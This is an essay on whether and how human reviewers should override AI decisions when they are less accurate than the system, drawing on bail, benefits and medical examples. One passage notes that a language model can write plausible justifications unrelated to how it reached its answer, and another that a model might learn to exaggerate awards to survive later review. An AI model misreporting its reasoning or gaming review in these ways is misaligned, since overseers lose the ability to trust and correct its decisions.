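# Overriding AI decisions when the human reviewer knows less than the system

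## What an override is and what changes when the reviewer knows less

An override is a person's act of setting aside an automated decision. Government agencies, banks and hospitals use software, much of it now built on artificial intelligence (AI), to make decisions that officials and professionals used to make alone, such as whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit or whether a mark on the skin needs a biopsy. The software makes mistakes, and the people they harm want somebody to answer for them, so laws and internal rules often require that a person be able to override the system.

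The reviewer may well be worse at the task than the system. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers bring in automatic control because it outperforms the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is working. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, quotes her at length. Her point now applies well beyond control rooms. According to *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), AI systems match and sometimes beat people in medical diagnosis, geopolitical forecasting and misinformation detection.

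The reviewer here is the person who has the power to override the system but is less accurate than it at the task. Someone who can only object is not a reviewer in this sense. In 2020, for example, Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group whose members could object, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the algorithm applied.

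### Four forms of override

Suppose an AI system refuses a claim for housing support because tax records show a higher income than the claimant declared. A caseworker reads the file and thinks the refusal is wrong, because the extra income looks like a one-off payment of arrears. The next step depends on the form of override her agency allows.

Under **substitution**, she grants the claim and her decision replaces the system's. Everything then rests on her being right.

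Under a **veto**, she blocks the refusal without replacing it with her own decision. A default that the agency chose in advance then applies. For example, the claimant's existing payments might continue until somebody settles the matter.

Under **reject-and-reconsider**, she sends the refusal back with an objection (these arrears belong to an earlier year), and the system must decide again, taking the objection into account. It may grant the claim or refuse it again.

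Under **reject-then-confirm**, her rejection takes effect only if a second judgement supports it, perhaps one from a colleague who reads the same file. If the colleague agrees with the system's refusal, the refusal stands.

The last two names are descriptive labels, not established terms. The first two are easy to confuse because, on a yes-or-no claim, anyone who thinks "no" is wrong must think "yes" is right. The difference matters when the answer is an amount. A caseworker can often see that a weekly award of £14 must be a mistake without knowing the correct sum, and a veto lets her act on what she knows.

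### Systems that advise and systems that decide unless stopped

In the housing claim, the system had already refused. Other systems only recommend a decision, which has no effect until the reviewer acts on it. If a system's decision takes effect unless somebody stops it, a reviewer who is too busy to respond has in practice approved it.

The usual vocabulary for this goes back to work on remote-controlled underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels of automation. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter a popular idea that a system is either automated or it isn't. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, the origin of the time-limited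 veto, the computer goes ahead unless the person stops it first. At level 7 it acts and then reports, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

Most people know level 6 from a condensed table that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, in which the computer gives the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces the wording of the original three-page table from 1978, in which the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". The 1978 wording ties the length of the window to what the person needs, while the 2000 wording says only that the time is limited. A caseworker with two hundred refusals due to take effect at midnight has a restricted time to veto each of them, but not plenty of time.

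Johnson and colleagues also point out that the 1978 table covered, in the words of its title, "a single elemental decisive step". In a benefits claim, a person or a system must collect the records, work out the income, apply the rule and release the money. A veto over the last step gives the caseworker no control over what an earlier step left out. If software filters the options before she sees them and she has no other way of finding out what they were, a low level of automation on the scale shows little about who is in control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, also objects that a single scale makes more automation mean less human control, whereas designers could aim for high levels of both. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, though, Sheridan and Verplank never intended the levels as design guidance.

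Moving a system down to the advisory levels isn't enough to make it safe. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 documented incidents with deployed AI agents (systems that take actions for a user) into 12 kinds of failure, and every kind occurred at both of the autonomy levels it compares. The levels differed in the form the failures took, how far they spread and whether anyone could undo them. A collection of incidents can't yield failure rates, so one level may still fail less often than the other.

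In 2017, Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that in practice they frequently followed the tool. Some writers call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding on its own. That seems right, and it means that an agency can't tell from its written procedures whether its system only advises or effectively decides.

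### Three ways of knowing less

A reviewer can know less than the system in ways that call for different remedies.

The reviewer may be less accurate than the system on the same evidence. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, online workers read hotel reviews and judged which were genuine and which were fake. They were right 51% of the time, which is about chance, while a classifier working from the same text was right 87% of the time. The classifier was a linear model over word counts, simple enough for an analyst to inspect weight by weight, so the gap did not depend on using an opaque model.

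The reviewer may be unable to follow the system's reasoning, even if she is good at the task. Bainbridge argued that an operator can't check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, which she called "an impossible task". The EDPS adds that operators faced with complex or specialised data feel unqualified to object and leave the matter to the machine, even when the case needs their own judgement.

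The reviewer may also have less time. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. Some advisers might have judged better than the algorithm if they had had an hour for each person.

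Improving the system doesn't necessarily ease the time problem. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on the limited capacity of human reviewers, describes a hypothetical agency whose applications triple because AI makes them easier to produce, while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by half. The paper adds that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, so each remaining error is also harder to catch. It cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI gets more accurate.

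More staff would help the Polish advisers, and a clearer explanation of the system's reasoning might help a reviewer who can't follow it. Neither would help the people reading hotel reviews much. A procedure with reviewers like them has to benefit from their involvement without relying on their judgment being better than the system's.

### What such a reviewer still brings

She may have private information, meaning facts about the case that the system lacks. The claimant may have told her about a hardship that appears in no record. The EDPS uses nearly this example when it argues that a welfare system should pass a claim to a person if the income records conflict or if there are signs of undocumented hardship. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system when both have the same files can still be right about this case, and an accuracy test on shared files won't show that. Private information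 such as a letter from the landlord is much stronger evidence than a feeling that the claimant seemed honest, and the hotel-review result is a reason to be wary of such feelings.

The reviewer may have the authority to make value judgments. A system's accuracy in predicting which claimants will turn out to be ineligible doesn't determine how many wrongful refusals an agency should accept to prevent one wrongful payment, or whether a family should lose its rent money over a late form. Someone with a mandate has to decide those questions, though they may not decide them well. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending showed no tendency to follow fair recommendations over unfair ones and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

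The reviewer may also carry legal responsibility. Berger and colleagues note that a human expert can answer for a decision in a way that an algorithm can't, and rules such as the EU's AI Act call for human oversight in high-stakes uses. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that having a second AI do the checking still leaves a need for a person, because somebody accountable must verify the second AI's work. Responsibility is a reason to keep a person involved, but it gives no reason to expect her corrections to be good, and there is a fair amount of evidence that overrides often lower accuracy.

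### A hundred claims

Some arithmetic makes the problem easier to see. Suppose an agency has 100 claims, each with a correct answer of yes or no. The system gets 90% of them right and the reviewer, working alone, gets 70%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the reviewer is right 70% of the time whether or not the system is. The claims then fall out like this:

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
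|---|---|---|
| **System right** | 63 | 27 |
| **System wrong** | 7 | 3 |

The reviewer and the system disagree on 34 claims, and the system is right on 27 of them. If the reviewer substitutes her own answer every time they disagree, she corrects 7 errors and introduces 27, so accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. This is her own accuracy, because every final answer is now the one she would have given without the system. If she could override only the 7 errors, accuracy would rise to 97%. She can't catch the remaining 3 because she and the system give the same wrong answer on those claims.

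Assuming independence probably overstates how many of the system's errors the reviewer can catch, because a misleading document can fool both of them and some claims are hard for everybody. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, a second person who judged without AI help sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and the first person was wrong. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person sided against it only 47% of the time. Under independence those two figures would be about equal, so the cases the AI gets wrong seem to be harder for people as well. Replacing all of the system's answers with the reviewer's gives 70% accuracy however much their errors overlap, but the overlap limits what she could correct by overriding selectively. She could correct none of the system's 10 errors if she were wrong on all of them, and could in principle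 bring accuracy to 100% if she were right on all of them.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough independent checking. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy dropped significantly, even among the experienced ones. In the example of the hundred claims, a reviewer with complete automation bias would accept every AI decision and leave accuracy at 90%, which is better than the colleague who always trusts her own judgement. But she would also let through the 7 errors she could have spotted, and her signature would give the false impression that she had checked the decisions.

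A useful reviewer, unlike both of these, can tell the system's wrong decisions from its right ones. Psychologists who study how people pick signals out of noise call this ability discrimination, and it is separate from a general readiness to accept or reject. For example, two reviewers might each override 10 of the 34 disagreements. The first finds 6 of the system's 7 errors and wrongly reverses 4 good decisions, so accuracy rises to 92%. The second finds 2 errors and reverses 8 good decisions, so accuracy falls to 84%. Both override equally often, but the second does no better than someone picking 10 files at random.

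Berger and colleagues measure discrimination and response bias separately, using the rates at which people adopt correct AI advice that contradicts their own view (the hit rate, H) and incorrect advice that does so (the false alarm rate, F). The standard formulas are d′ = z(H) − z(F) for discrimination and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] for response bias, where z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means that a person can't tell good advice from bad, and a positive c means that she tends to reject advice whatever its quality. Across their datasets, people adopted correct contrary advice 34% of the time and incorrect contrary advice 20% of the time, giving a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6. These people were only slightly able to tell good advice from bad and had a strong tendency to reject it, which is the opposite of automation bias. The AI in those datasets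 was right only 77% of the time on average, and people might defer more to a better one. If the reviewer of the hundred claims behaved the same way, she would correct between 5 and 6 of the system's errors and reverse about 18 of its good decisions, for a final accuracy of roughly 78%.

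## Finding out whether the reviewer's overrides would help

Whether this reviewer's overrides help depends on how often they are right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 78% isn't enough to show that she should stop overriding, because accuracy counts every mistake equally. An agency might think it much worse to refuse rent money to a family that qualifies than to pay one that doesn't.

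### The break-even rule

Suppose that leaving a wrong decision in place costs r times as much as overturning a right one. If overturning a right decision costs 1 unit, an override that corrects an error saves r units. Write p for override precision, which is the share of overrides in which the system was wrong and the override put it right. The average gain per override is

p × r − (1 − p)

and this is above zero when

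p > 1/(1 + r).

If the two mistakes cost the same, r is 1 and more than half of the overrides have to be right. If r is 4, anything above one in five will do. A reviewer of the hundred claims who overrides all 34 disagreements is right 7 times, so her precision is about 21%, and her overrides pay only if r exceeds 27/7, or about 3.9. The same sum works for the other reviewers of those claims:

| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Good decisions reversed | Override precision | Overrides pay if r exceeds |
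|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides every disagreement | 7 | 27 | 21% | 3.9 |
| Behaves like the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets | 5.6 | 17.8 | 24% | 3.2 |
| Overrides 10 files and can spot errors | 6 | 4 | 60% | 0.7 |
| Overrides 10 files and can't spot errors | 2 | 8 | 20% | 4.0 |

Precision is enough to decide whether a reviewer's overrides are better than leaving the system alone. Choosing between reviewers also requires comparing their total gains, where each gain is r times the number of errors corrected, minus the number of good decisions reversed. The reviewer who can spot errors gains 6r − 4 and the one who overrides every disagreement gains 7r − 27, so the first is the better choice when r is below 23.

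The value of r also depends on the direction of the override. Suppose the agency considers a wrongful refusal five times as bad as a wrongful payment. When a caseworker wants to overturn a refusal, r is 5 and her precision must be above 17%. When she wants to overturn a grant, r is one fifth and her precision must be above 83%. A caseworker whose precision is 21% in both directions should be free to overturn refusals but not grants.

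When the answer is an amount, the reviewer can also replace one wrong figure with another. The agency should then compare r times the share of overrides that correct an error with the share that replace a right decision with a wrong one. It can leave out overrides that swap one wrong figure for another if the swap makes no difference to the harm done.

The system gets 10% of the claims wrong, so if r is above 9, the agency would gain by overriding decisions picked at random. That would mean that somebody had tuned the system with the wrong assumptions about how serious each kind of mistake is, and the agency should retune it. A reviewer who leans towards the less serious mistake can look useful for the same reason, even if she can't tell a wrong decision from a right one, so an evaluation has to separate the effect of her lean from that of her skill.

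### Bail judges and the people they detain

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) did this for bail judges, who decide whether a defendant goes free before trial. Their article, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies*, and a 2023 working paper gives the details. In the large American city they studied, the law allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. An algorithm scores both risks from 1 to 6 and recommends release or detention. The judge sees the scores along with facts the algorithm doesn't use, such as a pretrial officer's note about mental illness. Across 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the 62 judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended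 detaining.

To control for leniency, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 85% of defendants, they ask how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. A judge can therefore do better or worse than the algorithm only by ranking defendants differently, not by being stricter or more lenient than its designers.

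It is hard to tell whether a judge was right to detain a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, because nobody can observe whether that defendant would have missed a court date. Economists call this a selection problem, and it occurs wherever a decision determines whether anybody observes the outcome. A benefits agency has the same problem if it audits the claims it pays but never rechecks the ones it refuses.

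The researchers got round this by using the court's rota, which gave people arrested at the same time and place a strict judge or a lenient one more or less by chance, so the judges faced similar defendants. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, fitted a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% if every defendant had been released. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score to estimate how the algorithm would have done at any release rate. The results depended almost entirely on the rota. When the researchers ignored it and assumed the best or the worst about everyone in detention, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

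Using the rota, the researchers estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rates. The 90% estimate fell to no lower than 87% when the researchers extrapolated as little as possible, and rose to 95% when they replaced the city's simple points system with a modern machine-learning model. They also estimated that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. That estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the evidence that most judges are worse than chance is much weaker than the evidence that most are worse than the algorithm.

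The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. A judge's performance in the first half of her cases also predicted her performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise.

### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues compared judges to find out what those who beat the algorithm did differently. They put judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm in a low-skill group and everyone else in a high-skill group. The high-skill group therefore included more than the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm, but as a group it still beat the algorithm by 1.5 points of misconduct. Both groups overrode at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Neither years on the bench nor a law degree predicted which group a judge was in, but former police officers were 25 points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

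The researchers then trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from the same data the algorithm had. Its predictions simulate how each judge would decide if she weighed the recorded facts as usual but used nothing else. The high-skill judges did better than their simulated versions, and the low-skill judges did worse. So whatever the judges added from outside the algorithm's data seems to have improved the high-skill judges' decisions and worsened those of the low-skill judges.

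Low-skill judges were reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people whose files listed aggravating factors, which did predict it. Low-skill judges set money bail more often, while high-skill judges made more use of conditions such as drug treatment and supervision. After a hearing for an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, but high-skill judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the high-skill ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, and less on race.

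This evidence about motives and methods is weaker than the main result, as the researchers say. A survey of 28 people can't establish much. It does suggest that private information can hurt as well as help, since all the judges had some and most would have done better to ignore it.

Telling judges that the public is watching probably won't fix this. A follow-up paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

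### Evidence from other tasks

Bail judges aren't unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Where the person was better alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better alone, as it is for the reviewer here, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

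In those same experiments, where the AI did better than people, people with AI help still did much better than people without it (g = 0.74). If an agency compares its new process with the manual one it replaced, it will probably see an improvement, and it may never notice that the system would have done better still without the reviewer.

One team discussed by Vaccaro and colleagues used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same 73% accuracy on different tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% and people with the AI got 69%, four points below the AI alone. On identifying birds, people alone got 81% and people with the AI got 90%. The suggested reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement on it. The meta-analysis did not test this hypothesis, but it fits the bail results well enough.

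The averages are only a rough guide, because results varied enormously from one experiment to another. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they involved older systems, and researchers chose the tasks for the laboratory. In more than 95% of the set-ups, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the experiments are evidence about substitution and can't settle how well a veto or a second confirming judgement would work. Adding explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference on average.

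In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 people online a prediction task and let them choose a recommendation from either an algorithm or an equally accurate participant. Some people had to accept the recommendation unchanged, and others could adjust it. People chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and 7 percentage points more often if they could adjust its answer. But they were less likely to adjust the least accurate recommendations, and being able to make adjustments made the final decisions less accurate.

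That is worse than intervening at random, which would affect the worst recommendations as often as the others. This was one experiment with online volunteers, and Sele and Chugunova say the outcome probably depends on how reliable the system is, how expert the reviewer is and whether she can see and understand the inputs. Still, an agency that allows overrides because it expects them to catch the system's worst mistakes should check whether they do.

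### Why experience may not settle it

A reviewer may not find out whether she or the system is better, even after working beside it for a few years, as De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) show mathematically in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*

De Véricourt and Gurkan give the example of a doctor who supervises a machine that recommends biopsies. She learns whether the machine was right only if she does the biopsy. If she doesn't, she sees no result and her opinion of the machine doesn't change. They call this limit verification bias.

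An example with invented numbers shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the doctor knows that the machine is one of two models. The good model is better than she is, and flags 90% of cancers and 10% of harmless moles. The poor model is worse than she is, and flags 80% of cancers and 20% of harmless moles. If she trusts the machine and biopsies only the moles it flags, each cancer she finds multiplies her odds that it is the good model by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Each false alarm multiplies them by 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, which cancels the effect of nearly six correct flags. She never sees the machine's main benefit, the harmless moles it correctly left unflagged. On average over many patients, her trust in a good machine will fall if fewer than about 40% of the moles are cancerous.

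When the doctor's trust has fallen far enough, she goes back to her own judgement and does biopsies on some moles that the machine had cleared. She finds that it was often right about them and begins to trust it again. Then false alarms accumulate and her trust falls once more. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends, so the doctor keeps overruling a machine that is better than she is.

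The opposite failure happens when the condition is common. If more than about 60% of the moles are cancerous, most of the poor model's flags turn out to be correct, and the doctor may end up convinced that it is the good one. Seeing more cases doesn't eliminate this risk.

ESMT Berlin, where both researchers work, points out that the doctor in this model needn't dislike machines, a common explanation for stubborn overriding, because the way her work is organised is enough to stop her learning. The argument is a theorem about a simplified doctor, and real doctors eventually hear about missed cancers. But a caseworker who never hears again from the people she refused is in much the same position as the model's doctor.

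The proofs also show that the doctor's belief does settle on the truth if she decides on biopsies entirely by her own judgement and only afterwards compares the results with the machine's answers. This works because the machine no longer influences which of its answers she gets to check.

### Running a trial

An agency can use that idea before it gives anybody the power to override. It should first write down what counts as a right decision and what r is in each direction. If it chooses r after seeing the results, somebody will be tempted to pick the value that justifies what the agency already does.

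Next, it randomly selects real cases and randomly assigns them, so that easy cases don't go to particular reviewers. The reviewer decides each case without seeing the system's answer. She should have all the information she would have on the job, including a phone call with the claimant if she would normally make one. A trial that gives her only the system's data excludes private information.

The reviewer needs to decide before seeing the system's recommendation because the recommendation can change the decision. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40%. If the agency records only what the reviewer decides after seeing the system's answer, it can't tell whether the reviewer agreed with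 the system or deferred to it. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) presents a model of human responses to algorithms that separates whether a person complies with a recommendation from what they would have decided without one.

The agency can't tell from blind judgements alone which disagreements the reviewer would act on. It needs a second set of cases in which reviewers see the system's answer straight away, as they would in practice, and decide whether to override it. Asking the same person to judge a case blind and then reconsider it would take fewer cases, but a reviewer who has already committed to an answer may defend it.

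Then someone has to find out whether the reviewer or the system was right. Measuring override precision requires checking only the cases where they disagree, which are 34 out of 100 in the running example. The agency should also check a random sample of the cases where they agree, or it will miss the errors that both made. In a benefits agency, checking might mean fully investigating the claim, whether the agency paid or refused it. Where that's impossible, as it is for people in detention, randomly assigning cases to strict and lenient reviewers allows the kind of estimate that the bail researchers made, though it requires many cases and some trust in the line they drew.

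If the cases have no observable outcome, a panel of experts can label them. The panel shouldn't know which answer came from the system, but it should see any private information the reviewer used. Otherwise it will mark her down for using a fact the panel didn't have, such as that the landlord has already started eviction proceedings.

The agency can now estimate precision for each reviewer and each type of case, and compare it with 1/(1 + r). An average over all reviewers could be badly misleading. In the bail data, it would have hidden the 10% of judges who were worth listening to. A reviewer's precision might also be above 1/(1 + r) on claims with conflicting income records and far below it on everything else.

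Small samples give noisy estimates. A reviewer with 7 correct overrides out of 34 has a 95% confidence interval for precision of roughly 10% to 37%, so her break-even r could be anywhere from under 2 to nearly 9. Narrowing the interval to 5 percentage points either way takes about 250 overrides, or around 740 cases at that rate of disagreement. The bail study had about 600 cases per judge on average, and Angelova and colleagues still considered most of their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on. They used shrinkage, a standard technique that pulls each judge's estimate towards the group average in proportion to how noisy it is. Before an agency considers granting override rights by track record, it should do the same and then check, as they did, that the first half of each reviewer's record predicts the second half.

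Finally, the agency should look directly for private information. As in the bail study, it can train a model to predict the reviewer's blind decisions from the system's own data, then test whether she does better than the model. If she does, she probably knows something useful, and the agency should ask her what it is. Sometimes it will be a fact that a form could collect. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving such facts to the algorithm, which may well help more than an override because the algorithm can use them in every case, not just those that reach a good reviewer.

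### If accuracy isn't the only purpose

Someone might object that this treats review as a way to raise accuracy, when those who call for human oversight often care as much about fairness or accountability. Such oversight has become central to efforts to regulate government algorithms, as Green (2022) notes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*.

The bail study's method works partly because the law gives bail judges one permissible aim. Angelova and colleagues warn that the method is much harder to apply to sentencing or college admissions, where decision-makers may properly weigh several aims and an algorithm often predicts only some of them. Scoring a sentencing judge on reoffending alone would count mercy as an error. If a caseworker's mandate covers hardship, the agency has to include hardship in its definition of a right decision before the trial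 starts.

But an agency that appeals to other values still has to measure, and it can measure fairness, for example. About a third of the bail judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm among defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Judges who did better on accuracy also tended to do better on fairness, so there was no sign that the low-skill judges were giving up accuracy to be fair.

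Another purpose of allowing overrides is to make staff more willing to use the system, and an agency can measure this too. Sele and Chugunova's participants were 7 points more willing to use the algorithm if they could adjust it. If staff would otherwise ignore the system and do worse by themselves, some loss of accuracy from overrides might be justified.

A claimant may also simply want to explain her circumstances to a person and have that person answer for the outcome, a benefit that is harder to count. This is a good reason to give her a hearing but a weaker reason to let the caseworker override the system, because a caseworker can listen, explain and take responsibility without that power. A caseworker who overrides the system at every disagreement adds 20 wrong decisions to the hundred claims, and some of those will be refusals of people whom the system had correctly approved. An agency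 may decide to accept these errors for the sake of the benefit, but it should know how many to expect before it does.

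## Deciding what the reviewer may overrule and what takes effect meanwhile

An agency that knows how good its reviewers are can write an override rule to suit them. The rule has to specify which objections count, whether the reviewer may replace the system's answer with her own, and whether she may overrule refusals, approvals or both. It also has to specify which cases she reviews and what happens to the claimant while a case is open.

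### Which objections count

An agency could let its caseworker overrule any refusal she disagrees with, which lawyers call review on the merits, or only refusals with a particular kind of defect. Courts have long used the narrower arrangement, because judges with no training in medicine or engineering regularly review the decisions of agencies full of doctors and engineers.

A UK court hearing such a case asks whether the agency followed a fair procedure, stayed within its legal powers and reached a decision within the range of reasonable responses. The agency must also have considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, and it must sometimes give reasons. The court typically doesn't ask whether the agency was right, as Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, explains in *AI and Public Law* (2025). A judge can find that an agency ignored a medical report without knowing what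 treatment the report supports.

Similarly, a caseworker might overrule a refusal because the system never received the landlord's letter, because it applied last year's income limit, or because nobody gave the claimant a chance to explain the tax record.

US courts defer more on some questions than on others. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a court sets aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and if the agency held a formal hearing, the court checks whether "substantial evidence" supports its findings of fact. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* ruling of 2024, judges have decided for themselves what a statute means. Appeal courts similarly review trial judges' legal conclusions afresh ("de novo") but overturn many of their findings of fact only for "clear error".

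Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, suggest the same split for AI. If the question is only about accuracy, such as whether to flag a spot on an X-ray, the reviewer would step in only for clear error. If the model itself may be unfair or badly specified, people would examine it afresh. Their example is a hospital algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to estimate how much care they needed, and so recommended less care for Black patients than for others who were equally ill. Somebody reading one file at a time would probably miss that, so Cohen and colleagues suggest reviewing similar cases together, as courts sometimes do.

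A clear-error test works only if the reviewer's confidence is a good guide to whether she is right, and for many reviewers it isn't. A missing fact is a safer ground for overruling the system because a colleague can check whether the fact was in the file. Suppose 8 of the caseworker's 34 disagreements with the system rest on a fact it never had, and she is right about 5 of those. If the agency lets her overrule only these 8 decisions, the share of her overrides that are correct rises from 21% to 63%, and final accuracy rises from 70% to 92%. However, 2 errors she would otherwise have corrected now stand. She may also learn to describe an ordinary disagreement as a missing fact, so somebody should check a sample of her stated grounds.

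A lack of reasons is harder to use as a ground for overruling software. Leis (2023), in *Judicial Review of Commissioner HAL 9000*, argues that US courts can't assess the "reasoned decisionmaking" of an opaque AI as they would that of a human adjudicator. UK courts distrust reasons that an official produces only after a challenge. Sales would be somewhat more accepting of late reasons for automated decisions, but would still scrutinise them carefully, especially where the responsible official can't explain the result herself. A language model can also write a plausible justification on the spot that has little to do with how it reached its answer. A reviewer can reasonably reject a decision that comes without reasons, but the presence of reasons is only weak evidence that the decision is sound.

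Judges defer to agencies partly because the legislature gave agencies the decision, but no legislature gave it to the software, so the comparison with courts fails here too. Sales warns that an official with a discretionary power must not refuse to consider relevant factors that the algorithm wasn't trained on. A public agency's list of grounds for overruling should therefore allow any relevant fact, including ones its designers didn't foresee.

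An agency should not assume that people will stay better than machines at questions of law. *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026) quotes Justice Elena Kagan of the US Supreme Court, who thought that the AI model Claude "did an exceptional job" on a very difficult constitutional question. That is one judge's impression of one answer, but if models do become better at law than most reviewers, the case for leaving legal questions to a human reviewer will rest on the reviewer's authority to settle them.

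### Whether she may supply her own answer

A reviewer with a valid objection may still not know the right answer. Political scientists have studied a similar problem in legislatures, where members vote on bills written by committees that know far more than they do. An open rule lets the legislature amend a bill however it likes, while a closed rule makes it choose between the bill as written and the status quo. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, asked why a majority would ever choose to give up its power to amend.

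In their model, the result of a policy is the policy plus an unknown amount, equally likely to fall anywhere in a fixed range. The committee can pay to learn this amount, and it wants a somewhat higher result than the legislature does. For example, the bill might set a housing award, where the right figure could be anywhere within a £100 range and the committee would like awards to be £5 higher than the legislature would.

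If the legislature can amend, it will take £5 off any honest proposal. The committee therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and the legislature, knowing this, can learn only roughly where the right figure lies. If the legislature can't amend, the committee usually gets its extra £5, but the award then reflects what it knows. Write b for the gap between what the two want, as a fraction of the range, and N for the number of bands (low, middling, high and so on) that the legislature can tell apart. Its average squared error is

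open rule: 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

closed rule: (4b)³/12 + b²

The closed-rule formula assumes a status quo in the middle of the range. Taking square roots gives the typical error in pounds:

| Committee wants awards higher by | Typical error, open rule | Typical error, closed rule |
|---|---|---|
| £5 | £12.60 | £5.60 |
| £10 | £17.60 | £12.40 |
| £16 | £21.50 | £21.80 |

With no information, the typical error would be £28.90. If the two sides want the same thing, the committee has no reason to exaggerate and the open rule works perfectly. The closed rule helps a lot if they want nearly the same thing, but its advantage is gone by the time they are £16 apart. Gilligan and Krehbiel find that with a somewhat wider gap, the closed rule is worth having only if the committee wouldn't otherwise study the question. With a very wide gap, the legislature should keep its right to amend.

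*The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2018) tested a later version of the theory in a laboratory, with two committee members. The members' information improved the legislature's decisions even when the members were biased.

Much of this reasoning doesn't apply to software. A benefits system analyses each claim equally thoroughly whether or not a caseworker can change the result, so a closed rule can't improve its analysis. The rule might still affect the people who build the system, who could lose interest in improving it if staff rewrite everything it produces. An ordinary model doesn't exaggerate to allow for later amendments, though it might learn to if the agency retrained it on which awards survived review. If the system tends to make low awards, the agency can often retune it, which is easier than changing what a committee wants.

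The model also assumes that the legislature makes the best possible use of what it learns, so its amendments never make things worse through incompetence. The main reason to give a caseworker only a veto is that she might amend a decision incompetently and make it worse.

A veto's usefulness depends on what takes effect when the reviewer blocks a decision. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, a committee can get what it wants from a legislature when the status quo is bad, because almost any bill is an improvement. Similarly, if blocking a £14 award leaves the claimant with nothing, a sensible caseworker will let the award stand. An agency that wants her to use the veto should choose a default she finds acceptable, such as last month's award.

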